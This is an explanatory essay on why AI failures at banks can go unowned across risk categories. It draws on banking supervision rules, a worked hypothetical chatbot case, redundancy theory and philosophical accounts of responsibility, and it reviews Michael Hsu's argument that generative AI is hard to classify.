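# AI harms that fall between risk categories and have no owner

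## Risk categories and what it means to own a risk

Large organisations list the things that can go wrong for them in a risk taxonomy, which groups them under headings such as fraud, cyber-attack or supplier failure. They give each heading to a team that knows the subject. Regulators write taxonomies too, partly to compare one firm's losses with another's.

The arrangement works for events that fit one category, but failures of artificial intelligence (AI) often fit several. When a company's chatbot gives customers wrong information, the cause may be a flaw in a statistical model, the model may belong to a supplier, and the company may have broken its duty to inform customers correctly. Several teams then have a reason to act, but each also has a reason to wait for the others. If they all wait, the harm has no owner. An owner is a person or team that must detect the harm, record it, fix its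 cause and answer for it, or make sure that others do.

Banking is a useful example because bank supervisors have written down both the risk categories and the duties. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, warns in a footnote to *Operational risk* (2026) that a bank with an inconsistent taxonomy is more likely to overlook risks and to leave nobody responsible for assessing and controlling them.

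### The five categories

Five categories are relevant to AI failures at banks: operational, model, conduct, cyber and third-party risk. The teams that own them have different names at different banks.

Operational risk is the broadest category. The Basel Committee defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk, so a chatbot error that harms only a bank's reputation does not count as an operational loss. In larger banks, a central operational risk function designs the methods for managing these risks. It is separate from the units that do business with customers and typically draws on compliance, legal, finance and IT staff.

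Model risk concerns quantitative tools such as credit scores. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US central bank issued with two other regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is then the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, including those that follow from decisions based on their output. Even an accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it. A specialist model risk group usually holds this category, and its validators check the work of the people who build the models. (The US regulators left generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, outside this guidance.)

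Conduct risk has no common definition. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) leaves board members and senior managers to define it for their own bank's business. Its examples of misconduct are mis-selling financial products, breaking rules on tax, sanctions or money laundering, and manipulating markets. The compliance team is most likely to hold the category, since it manages the legal risk of breaking rules. Because each bank writes its own definition, banks may differ on whether a chatbot's wrong answers count as conduct risk.

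Cyber risk requires an attacker. The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts detailed rules for banks in the EU. Its *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025) uses the definition of a cyber-attack in DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. That definition covers malicious incidents in which someone attempts to destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal, gain unauthorised access to or make unauthorised use of an asset. Technology losses without an attack have a separate label, "ICT risk – Other than cyber". An information security team normally deals with attacks, while IT operations staff deal with ordinary breakdowns.

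Third-party risk comes from relying on outside suppliers. The Basel Committee's *Third-party risks* (2026) defines a third-party service provider as an entity or individual that performs services, activities, functions, processes or tasks directly for a bank. The provider's own suppliers count as "nth parties", and a bank may depend on them without a contract with them. A vendor-management team, sometimes part of procurement, usually keeps the register of suppliers and monitors their performance. Some banks have a central function that monitors all their suppliers.

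### The three lines

Banks also divide responsibility by role, under a scheme called the three lines, or three lines of defence. The first line is the business units. They take risks in the course of their work, and the Basel Committee describes them as having "ownership" of those risks. The second line is risk management and compliance staff who are independent of the business. They set methods, form their own view of the risks, and challenge the business when they disagree. The third line is internal audit. Auditors review the work of the other two lines, report to the board, and check that managers respond promptly to the problems they raise.

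According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a risk-software company, the UK's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used a three-lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, popularised the model with a position paper in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" from its name in 2020. The IIA (2026) published a refreshed statement on 8 July 2026, aimed mainly at boards. The core structure is unchanged, as Protecht points out, and management still "owns and manages risks". The second line supplies expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, but how much authority this gives it is disputed. In GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, a commentator argues that risk teams may recommend policies and standards, but management and often the board must approve them.

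People in banks therefore use the word "own" in two ways. A lending unit owns the risks of lending because it does the lending. The model risk group "owns" model risk more loosely, because it has the expertise and writes the procedures. Dealing with a harm usually takes both kinds of owner. Lending staff may not know how to test a language model (software that generates text in reply to text), and model specialists may not know what the bank charges for early repayment. The lending unit knows which specialists to call if an event plainly belongs to one category, but if the event straddles several, the unit remains the formal owner and may struggle to find anyone who will take on the technical work.

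The boundary between the first two lines is also less clear than the scheme suggests. The Basel Committee counts support functions such as operations and technology as part of the business units, so a team that runs a bank's servers sits in the first line even though it sells nothing. Where one unit has both first-line and second-line functions, the bank is supposed to document which functions belong to each line. Michael Hsu, who ran the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, doubts that the lines carry over easily to AI. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he asks who is first line and who is second when a bank adopts an AI coding platform to rework old software, but does not answer the question.

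### Cause, event and impact

Part of the trouble is that risk categories describe different stages of a failure. *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk* (Moosa, 2007) distinguishes the cause (why something went wrong), the event (what happened), and the effect, or impact (the resulting loss). Suppose an employee leaves a storeroom unlocked, a thief takes twenty laptops, and the bank writes off their value. The unlocked door is the cause, the theft is the event, and the write-off is the impact. Payments to customers and regulatory penalties are also impacts.

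Managers need all three for different purposes. They look at causes to decide what to change, and at events because that is where losses become visible. But causes do not match up neatly with events or impacts. Moosa calls the relations complex and indeterminate, and cites Peccia's earlier complaint that people in the field still commonly confused causes with effects. Peccia preferred to classify losses by the area of the financial results they affect, because he thought classifying them by cause was prone to error.

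The five categories mix these stages, and some of them describe something else again.

| Category | What the label picks out | Team that usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | A broad set of causes: processes, people, systems, external events | Central operational risk function |
| Model | The kind of tool that was wrong or that people misused | Model risk group |
| Conduct | A kind of behaviour towards customers or markets | Compliance |
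| Cyber | A means of attack | Information security |
| Third-party | The source of the failed product or service | Vendor management |

One event can therefore satisfy all five descriptions. If a criminal breaks into a supplier's computers and alters a credit-scoring model, and the bank then overcharges its customers, every team in the table could reasonably claim the case. The EBA found the same overlap when it wrote its taxonomy, and removed a planned category for cyber losses because they could span its other categories. It now treats cyber, model and third-party risk as attributes, or flags. A bank assigns each loss to one of the seven main event types and may add several flags to it.

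A database entry can carry three flags without conflict, but the flags don't settle which of three departments leads the investigation, and each may assume that another is doing so. There are still good reasons to tie categories to departments. Moosa links litigation to the legal department, system failures to IT and errors in the books to accounts, and he argues that sorting risks by department encourages each one to monitor and manage its own. That argument is persuasive for a bookkeeping error, which the accounts department can recognise and correct, but weaker for a failure that begins at a supplier and ends with a misinformed customer.

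### The four duties of an owner

It helps to break ownership into tasks, because a team can carry out some of them and neglect the rest.

Detecting a harm means noticing that it has happened. The Basel Committee expects business units to identify the risks in their own work. It notes that banks typically log both the date an event occurred and the date someone discovered it. The gap between those dates is how long detection took.

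Recording a event means entering it where others can find it, with enough detail to compare it with similar events. In a bank, business units report operational losses, and the bank classifies them using its taxonomy. Good records also cover near misses, which cause no loss but may reveal a weakness.

A bank that refunds an overcharged customer has repaired the damage. To fix the cause, it must also find out why the overcharge happened and which control should have stopped it, then make a change that prevents the next one. The Basel Committee describes this kind of analysis as part of sound event management.

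Answering for the harm means explaining it to customers, supervisors and the board, and paying any compensation owed. A bank cannot pass this duty to a supplier. The Basel Committee holds that using outside providers should not diminish a bank's responsibility to its customers and supervisors, and that the board keeps ultimate responsibility for oversight even under a "shared responsibility" arrangement with a provider. These principles establish that the bank must answer to outsiders for the harm, but they are less helpful in deciding who inside the bank should deal with it, because the board is ultimately responsible for every third-party risk the bank runs and does not investigate chatbot errors itself.

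Different teams may perform the four duties, provided that someone makes sure all four get done. The Basel Committee tells senior managers to assign authority and responsibility clearly, and to make sure that operational risk staff coordinate with the staff who handle other risks and those who buy outside services. It warns that failing to coordinate could leave "significant gaps or overlaps".

### An example: the bank assistant

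A hypothetical case shows how the gaps arise. A bank's online customer assistant runs on a language model rented from a vendor. After the vendor updates the model, the assistant wrongly tells 4,000 borrowers that they can repay their loans early without a fee. The bank takes seven weeks to notice the error, then decides to honour the promise, which costs €45 per borrower, or €180,000 in all.

The vendor's update is one cause, and the bank's lack of any effective check afterward is another. The event is the series of wrong answers. The impact is the €180,000 and whatever trust the bank has lost among its borrowers.

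Each of the five teams could call this another team's problem, and none of them would need to argue in bad faith.

- The operational risk function could point out that no system went down and no employee skipped a step. What failed was a model, so the model risk group should investigate.
- The model risk group could reply that its procedures cover quantitative estimates, as in the Federal Reserve's definition, and that a sentence about repayment charges is not an estimate. The vendor also changed the model without the group's involvement, which makes it a matter for vendor management.
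- Vendor management could check the contract and find that the service was available throughout and that the vendor was free to update it. The false statement concerned the bank's own loan terms, so compliance should take the case.
- Compliance could agree that borrowers received misleading information. But no employee mis-sold anything, the bank kept the promise, and the underlying fault is technical. Compliance might send the case to the technology staff.
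- Information security could close the file quickly, because nobody attacked the bank.

Under the three lines model, the first line owns the risk, whatever the specialists think. That is right but incomplete, because the bank has more than one first-line unit connected to the case. The lending unit is responsible for the loans and their terms. A digital services unit may have chosen the assistant and may run it day to day. The lending unit might never have heard about the update, and the digital unit might not have known that the answer about repayment was wrong.

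Late detection accounts for most of the cost. If the wrong answers came at a steady rate, the assistant misinformed roughly 80 borrowers a day, at a daily cost of about €3,700. Catching the error at the end of the first week would have limited the total to about €26,000.

How the bank records the loss can determine whether it counts. According to the EBA, large EU banks include only net losses of at least €20,000, or €100,000 in some cases, when they calculate their annual operational loss. If the bank treats the wrong answers as a single event, the €180,000 loss exceeds both thresholds. If a complaints desk records them as 4,000 separate goodwill gestures of €45, each falls below both. Treating them as one event seems correct because one update caused all the wrong answers, but somebody has to notice that pattern first.

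The bank probably cannot repair the vendor's model, which caused the problem, but it can test the assistant's answers about charges after every update or ask the vendor for notice before the next one. Either step would need a team to take it on. The bank has satisfied its borrowers by honouring the promise, but it has not decided which team that would be.

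## Four ways an AI harm can lack an owner

A harm at a bank can lack an owner in four ways. People often confuse them because, from outside, they all look like a problem that nobody is dealing with. The remedy depends on which one applies.

### The four conditions

A harm can lack an owner because no category in the taxonomy describes it. Suppose a bank builds its own assistant, and a lonely customer starts talking to it every night instead of to her family. The bank loses no money, nobody attacks it, no supplier is involved, the assistant produces no estimates, and the bank defines misconduct as only mis-selling and market abuse. Her family may think the harm is serious, but no team's category covers it. Such cases are probably uncommon, because the definition of operational risk is so broad. They are most likely when the harm falls on somebody other than the bank, since that definition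 is based on the bank's own losses.

An exclusion is a sentence in a rule or contract that takes a system or loss out of a category that would otherwise fit. For example, US regulators left generative AI out of their model risk guidance, and the Basel Committee left reputational damage out of operational risk. Somebody chose each exclusion, usually for a reason, and can reverse it. An exclusion also rules out only one possible owner. The model risk group's rules may not cover a chatbot while the compliance team's rules still do, so the harm lacks an owner only if no other team takes it up.

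Overlap occurs when a harm fits several categories, and the harm goes unowned if each team leaves it to the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) describes the same danger in large organisations in *Designing Responsibility*: "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it".

A powerless owner has accepted responsibility for a harm but cannot change its cause. For example, a vendor management team may take charge of a faulty chatbot but have no contractual right to stop the vendor's updates. Thompson notes a similar mismatch among people who design organisations, where those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it and those with the power may not have known about it, though he adds that they usually should have. An audit can easily miss this problem because the risk register lists an owner.

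### A test for telling them apart

The test applies to one harm and one duty at a time, because a bank may have an owner for recording a harm but none for fixing its cause.

1. Compare the event with the written definition of every category, ignoring any exclusions for the moment. If no definition covers it, the category is missing.
2. Now apply the exclusions. If they remove every category that fitted, the harm is excluded.
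3. If two or more categories remain, look for evidence that a team has accepted the duty, such as a log entry or a named investigator. If there is none, the problem is overlap.
4. If a team has accepted the duty, ask whether it has the authority, money, technical access and contractual rights to carry it out. A team that accepts the job of fixing the cause and lacks any of these is a powerless owner.

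The four conditions do not cover two kinds of case. In the first, a harm fits a single category, but that category's team does nothing or the bank never appointed one. In the second, a team has accepted the duty and has every power it needs, but still neglects it. These are failures of staffing or discipline, and a new taxonomy would not fix them.

The bank assistant fails the test at the third step. The case doesn't fit cyber risk, and it doesn't fit model risk either if the group's rules follow the US guidance. It could still fall under operational, conduct or third-party risk, but no team has accepted the job of preventing a repeat. If the chief risk officer hands the case to vendor management, the condition changes from overlap to a powerless owner, because the contract lets the vendor update its model freely. A manager who checked only whether the case had an owner would wrongly think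 the problem was solved.

The duties show more precisely where the gaps are. The table below assumes that each team does only its usual work and has only its usual powers.

| Team | Detect | Record | Fix the cause | Answer for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational risk | Watches for outages and unusual losses, so sees nothing until refunds mount up | Can classify the loss once a business unit reports it | Can call for a review, but does not run the assistant | Can report the loss to the board |
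| Model risk | Could test the answers, but treats generated text as outside its procedures | Keeps a list of models that omits the assistant | Could design a test to run after each update | Has no contact with borrowers |
| Vendor management | Checks that the service is available, not that the answers are correct | Lists the vendor, but not the wrong answers | Could ask for notice of updates, but cannot insist on it | Can complain to the vendor |
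| Compliance | Could spot a pattern in complaints | Can log a possible breach of conduct rules | Can require correct wording, but cannot test the model | Can help explain the error to borrowers and supervisors |
| Information security | Watches for attackers | Notes that there was no attack | Has nothing to repair | Has nothing to explain |

The bank can record the loss reasonably well, provided that somebody reports it. Fixing the cause is harder because the useful work is split between two teams. The model risk group could write a test, and vendor management could ask for the notice the bank needs to know when to run it. Each step is less useful without the other, and neither team can change the vendor's model. The table omits the lending and digital services units because they belong to the first line, but one of them would probably have to pay for the test.

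### Whether overlap protects or endangers

Overlap can also be useful, and engineers add it on purpose. The political scientist Martin Landau defended it for public agencies in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Administrators of the time wanted each task to belong to only one agency. Landau replied with a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. He wrote that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" produce "geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a 2022 post on Acquisition Talk, a blog about US military purchasing).

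Jonathan Bendor, who also wrote about redundancy in government, illustrated the point with car brakes, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces. If each brake circuit has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, two fail together one time in a hundred and three fail together one time in a thousand. By contrast, Acquisition Talk calculates that a process without spares, in which all 100 steps must succeed and each works 99% of the time, succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

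Landau also argued that duplication exposes errors. In an organisation with the fewest possible parts, he wrote in the same paper, "error could not be detected". Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this to weapons programmes, where officials with only one project have nothing to compare it with. Similarly, the bank assistant's answers about repayment charges were the only ones anybody saw. A second, independent source would have shown the discrepancy.

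Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued against simply adding checkers in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that more guards could mean less security. One reason he gave was "social shirking", in which people or groups become less reliable "in the belief that others will take up the slack". He argued that engineers rarely consider this because spare machine parts, unlike people, are unaware of one another. Ting had already made a related criticism in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), arguing that earlier theorists took the behaviour of agencies as given and so avoided the collective action problems that arise when agencies respond to one another.

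Adding a second checker can reduce or increase the share of errors missed, depending on how much each checker relaxes. Suppose two people check the assistant's answers and their misses are independent. If each misses 20% of the errors, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 50%, both miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which is more than the 20% one careful checker would miss. Two checkers miss as many errors as one careful checker when each misses about 45%, the square root of 0.2. With more checkers, each can relax further before the group does worse than one careful person.

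| Independent checkers | Errors that all of them miss if each misses 20% | Individual miss rate at which the group only equals one careful checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 72% |

Five teams would therefore have to become very careless before shirking alone cancelled the benefit of having five. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, found no public data on whether guards relax that much, and showed that the result depends heavily on how their relaxation is modelled. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If guards fail independently, two are 84% effective together, five are 56% effective, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard leaves the others with 85% of their previous effectiveness.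 The force's combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92% and declines slowly as more guards are added, without ever reaching zero.

Bunn thought the multiplication more plausible. Many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run those sites evidently don't believe that guards become useless once there are six of them. Having more colleagues can also make guards try harder. Guards at some US plants admitted they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and a bigger force might persuade them to stay. Sagan offered a warning but did not recommend fewer guards.

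In a simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, shirking mattered less than another of Sagan's mechanisms, the common-mode error, in which one fault disables all the components. Common-mode errors made extra guards counterproductive, while shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. The model rests on assumptions because data on security are scarce.

Common-mode errors are a concern for a bank because its teams may all rely on the same information. Suppose two checkers both decide what to test by reading the vendor's notes on each update. If the notes mislead both into missing 10% of errors, and each independently misses 20% of the rest, both will miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 13.6% of errors. That is more than three times the 4% that both would miss if they were independent and each missed 20%. Adding checkers who read the same notes can't bring the rate below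 10%.

All these calculations assume that the checkers look for the same thing. According to Ghaffarzadegan, the risk analyst George Apostolakis objected to Sagan on this ground, doubting that extra guards count as redundancy when each may not be able to perform the required function. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a paper on military planning by Blanken and Lepore, separates "true redundancy" from "mission overlap", and a bank's risk teams seem closer to mission overlap. Information security looks for intruders and vendor management looks at service levels. Neither compares what the assistant tells borrowers with the terms of their loans. In the example, the error lasted seven weeks because nobody made that comparison, so neither Landau's multiplication nor Sagan's shirking explains the delay.

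Overlapping responsibility is more dangerous for fixing the cause of a harm than for detecting it. One alert person is enough to detect an error, whatever others do. A repair requires a team to spend its own budget and take the blame if the repair fails, so a team that expects another to step in has a reason to wait. The claim that overlap leaves harms without an owner is therefore persuasive for repairs but weaker for detection, where a second checker usually helps unless the first stops checking as a result.

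### Three ideas about responsibility

Philosophers and social scientists have their own names for cases in which responsibility seems to fall on no one, but they mostly ask who deserves blame or who must justify what happened. The four conditions concern who will do the work. A bank needs to keep these questions separate because it can answer one without answering the other.

#### The responsibility gap

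Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that we can justly hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator takes over control, and responsibility, from the manufacturer. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

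A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and his company loses money. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted that behaviour. Matthias also thinks society will not give such machines up, so he concludes that there is a "responsibility gap", a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for.

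The main objection to Matthias is that he asks for too much foresight. Thompson, writing about executives rather than machines, holds that they can be responsible for a particular mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the lift's manufacturer could be responsible for long waits in general, even if nobody could have predicted this one. Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he denies that statistics help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will.

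The objection seems stronger than the reply, at least for a business that chooses to deploy such a system. Insurers and engineers routinely act on statistical knowledge, and a firm can take precautions against a type of error without knowing when the next one will occur. The bank's assistant also doesn't fit the argument well, because it didn't learn to give wrong answers while in use. A vendor decided to change the model, and a bank decided to use it without an effective check.

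#### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) argues in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Two usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson rejects both as distortions. He would judge each person by whether their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion.

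In the 2017 chapter, Thompson uses these criteria to rebut some familiar excuses. One is that somebody else would have done the same thing. This is often true in a large organisation, but if it excused one official it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but much easier to say who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

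Thompson himself accepts an objection to this approach. Even after investigators have found everyone who made a mistake and blamed each in proportion, the harm can be larger than all their faults combined. Small errors by many people can produce a disaster that none of them could reasonably answer for in full. In response, he shifts attention to the people who had the knowledge and power to correct the organisation's structure, and asks organisations to name overseers for that task in future.

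The problem of many hands resembles overlap, but the two can occur separately as well as together. A bank may have one team that deals with every chatbot error and still be unable to tell which of thirty people caused the latest one. Conversely, a single careless employee may have caused an error that three risk teams are leaving to one another.

#### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) studied accidents in complex automated systems and their press coverage. Her term describes how people may misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over what the system did. She compares the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, which reprints a newspaper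 column, lists some of the people in that position: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

Law can create this pattern, as it does for pilots. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), US aviation regulations place responsibility on the pilot, and courts have consistently upheld this rule, even where the pilot had only partial control. The article distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to intend it. The way people arrange an automated system can shift blame onto its operator.

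The most serious objection to the idea is that an operator with limited control still has some control. Thompson uses Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose these alternatives, but he is responsible for choosing between them. A safety driver who could have braked in time is in a similar position, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse too much. Elish's definition still holds if we apply it case by case, comparing the blame an operator receives with what the operator could realistically have done, but it does not show that operators in automated systems are generally innocent.

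A powerless owner risks becoming a moral crumple zone. If the bank puts vendor management in charge of the assistant and the vendor's next update causes another error, the board may blame the vendor manager for not preventing it, even though the contract gave him no way to do so. He is a powerless owner from the time the bank assigns him the task, but he becomes a crumple zone only when people look for someone to blame.

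### Responsibility without ownership, and ownership without responsibility

The bank assistant can show the first combination. Suppose a senior executive approved it, knowing that language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. By Thompson's standard, that executive bears some moral responsibility for the wrong answers, even though nobody could have predicted the one about repayment charges. The bank also has to answer to its customers and supervisors, whatever the vendor did. Neither fact gives any team the job of testing the assistant. Even if the board cut the executive's bonus and the bank compensated every borrower, the next update could bring the error back, because the five risk teams would still be waiting for one another.

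Matthias describes the reverse case. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after landing. In a simpler version without learning, a technician steers the vehicle by radio through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it also ends up in a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for that loss and that society as a whole bears the cost.

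A space agency can still assign an owner to the accident. Its operations team could notice that the vehicle has stopped moving, log the loss, and keep the next vehicle away from similar-looking ground. The team's director could explain to the agency's funders where the money went. The team would then have carried out all four duties even though, if Matthias is right, nobody did anything wrong.

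## Whether AI is a model, software or a bought-in service

Each team could decline to take on the bank assistant partly because each could describe it as a different kind of thing. Michael Hsu, the former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, argues in his September 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre that banks run a high risk of putting generative AI in the wrong category, and that such mistakes tend to stay hidden until it is too late.

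### Hsu's argument

Hsu starts from the fact that banks govern models, software and services separately. They have frameworks for model risk and third-party risk, as well as software development procedures, usually under the IT department, that cover what programs do when they run.

He then argues that generative AI has features of all three. His example is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which calculates outputs from inputs, like a model. It also carries out tasks such as drafting memos and writing code, like software, and banks buy it from another company, like a service.

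He therefore thinks a bank would commit a "category error" if it governed such a system under one framework alone. A model risk group could validate the chatbot's answers and still overlook what the chatbot does when connected to other programs, or how much the bank depends on the supplier.

In his last and most ambitious step, Hsu cautiously suggests that a bank could apply all three frameworks and still commit a category error if none of them dealt with what is different about the technology. He names five properties that make it different.

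| Property | What Hsu means | The difficulty for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Input flexibility | Users give instructions in ordinary language | Attackers can too, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the AI reads |
| Black-box architecture | Neural networks are extremely hard to interpret | Staff may not discover why an answer was wrong, which hinders repair |
| Emergent behaviour | The system produces output well beyond what anyone programmed | Standard validation techniques do not work, and the system may state falsehoods |
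| Execution capabilities | AI "agents" act through connections to other systems, with little supervision | It is unclear who governs several agents working together, or who answers for them |
| Third-party dependencies | Banks rely on outside firms for the underlying models | The reliance is broader than on ordinary suppliers and closer to reliance on cloud computing |

These properties don't support the last step equally well. Hsu concedes that reliance on suppliers is old and that only its breadth and scale have changed. A bank can also avoid some of this reliance by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

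Hsu's case is stronger when he points to input flexibility and emergent behaviour. A validator can test a credit score on past loans, because the inputs have a fixed form and the bank knows which borrowers repaid. Nobody can list in advance everything a borrower might ask a chatbot, or everything it might reply. Hsu instead recommends "evals", sets of tests that measure how often a deployed system states falsehoods or makes other errors. He compares validation and evals to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick, though being good at one doesn't make someone good at the other.

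Hsu uses two examples to show that different AI systems fall under different frameworks. Coding platforms such as Cursor and Windsurf, which write and edit programs on request, may come under the software and third-party frameworks but not model risk management. A retrieval system looks up passages in the bank's documents and has a language model answer from them. If the bank builds one itself, Hsu says, it may come under the model and software frameworks but not the third-party one.

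Both classifications are less certain than they seem. A bank would probably build its retrieval system around a language model from an outside company, and Hsu himself lists heavy reliance on such companies among his five properties. Third-party rules would stop applying only if the bank ran the model itself. If programmers use a coding platform to rewrite a credit-scoring model, the model risk group would need to check the result, even though the platform is outside its remit.

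### Gap or double cover

A system can belong to several categories and still have an owner. A credit score that a bank buys from a supplier is already a model, a piece of software and a service, so it would naturally get three reviews. A gap appears only if the bank insists on one category per system, or if each team stays out because the others are involved. Review categories can overlap, unlike the categories an accountant uses to add up losses, where an overlap would count some losses twice.

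Most financial institutions treat third-party risk as a category of risk, but many now also treat it as a driver of other risks, according to *Third party ecosystem risk key challenges* by ORX, an association of financial firms that work together on operational risk.

Teams may also be keener to claim work than the bank assistant example implies. In a 1LoD survey reported by the trade publication Risk.net (*First line of defence dominates third-party risk management*), 86% of control functions believed that they alone were responsible for vendors. The respondents were first-line teams, so they may have just agreed that the first line is in charge, but a team that believes it has sole responsibility is not waiting for another team to act.

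A better defence of Hsu is that the three reviews are a case of mission overlap, because each examines something different. Validators examine a calculation, software testers check whether a program meets its specification, and vendor managers look at a company and its contract. The bank assistant could have rightly passed all three before launch, and the vendor's later update would still have caused it to give the wrong answers.

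Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has 100 possible faults: 40 in the calculation, 30 in the surrounding software, 20 on the supplier's side, and 10 that arise only when the parts work together. If each review catches 90% of the faults in its own area and none elsewhere, the three catch 81 and miss 19. Raising each review to 99% still leaves about 11, because nobody examines the last 10. If the three reviews were independent, like Bendor's brake circuits, and each caught 90% of all the faults, they would miss only one in a thousand. Hsu's last step therefore depends on how many faults belong to no single review, which he does not estimate.

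Hsu's most vivid example is an AI agent instructed to act as a portfolio strategist. It does research on the web, logs in to a brokerage and trades without further human involvement. The instructions come from a high school student's 2025 experiment with ChatGPT, in which a $100 portfolio gained 26.9% in about two months while an index of smaller US companies gained 4.8%. Hsu considers the existing frameworks for models, software and suppliers unfit for such an agent.

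The frameworks for models, software and bought-in services probably don't cover AI agents adequately on their own. But a bank that trades has other rules it could apply to an agent, such as limits on what each trader may buy and surveillance for market abuse. Hsu makes a similar point when he says banks might think of agents as employees, with managers and permissions. If those rules work for agents, the bank already has some way to control AI that the three frameworks miss.

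### Bond ratings and bank deposits

Hsu supports his warning with two financial failures. For a time before 2008, the market and regulators treated all debt with the top AAA rating as low-risk. That category included ordinary corporate bonds and the safest slices of prime mortgage pools, but also the top slices of securities that dealers had assembled from the middle-ranking slices of other pools. Hsu calls this under-classification, because one category covered things that differed too much. It was convenient for sellers, buyers and regulators, and he says it contributed significantly to the financial crisis.

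Hsu's other case is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Banks and supervisors sorted deposits into core and non-core, operational and non-operational, retail and wholesale, and interest-bearing or not. When the market lost confidence in the bank, the depositors who ran, there and at other banks, were those with balances above the insured limit. None of the usual categories separated them from other depositors, so Hsu treats the case as an example of an outdated taxonomy.

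The comparison with AAA ratings is a fair warning about convenient labels but a doubtful example of a bad category. An AAA rating was supposed to indicate a very low risk of default, and it is reasonable to have one class for such securities if everything in it qualifies. Many of the repackaged securities did not qualify, so the main error was in measuring their risk. Splitting the class in two would have helped only people who already suspected that one half was riskier. The comparison applies better to incentives in AI. A business unit in a hurry has a reason to call its chatbot a "tool" if tools get a lighter review than models, much as dealers had a reason to seek the AAA label.

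Supervisors may already have known about the danger from the deposits. Risk.net's *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* reports Federal Reserve vice-chair Michelle Bowman's view that they "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse. If she is right, better categories might have changed little, since supervisors who fail to act on a known risk may also fail to act on one that is better classified. Hsu could reply that knowing about one bank's weakness is different from having a measure that reveals it at every bank. This reply has some force, because depositors ran on other banks too.

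In both cases, a poor classification hid the size of a risk, which supports Hsu's claim that category errors delay detection. The cases are weaker evidence that several teams will each leave a harm for the others to handle, which depends on how people inside one organisation divide their work.

### Three ways to respond

Hsu expects banks to take one of three approaches and thinks it is too early to say which is best.

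A bank can fit AI into one or more of its existing frameworks, perhaps with an oversight committee to connect them. Hsu calls this approach "Shoehorn". The Australian Actuaries Institute has published an AI risk framework of this general kind, designed to fit within financial firms' existing risk structures. Under this approach, vendor management might take charge of the bank assistant, and the committee might ask the model risk group for a test. That would work if the committee could order and fund the test, but would achieve less if it could only discuss it.

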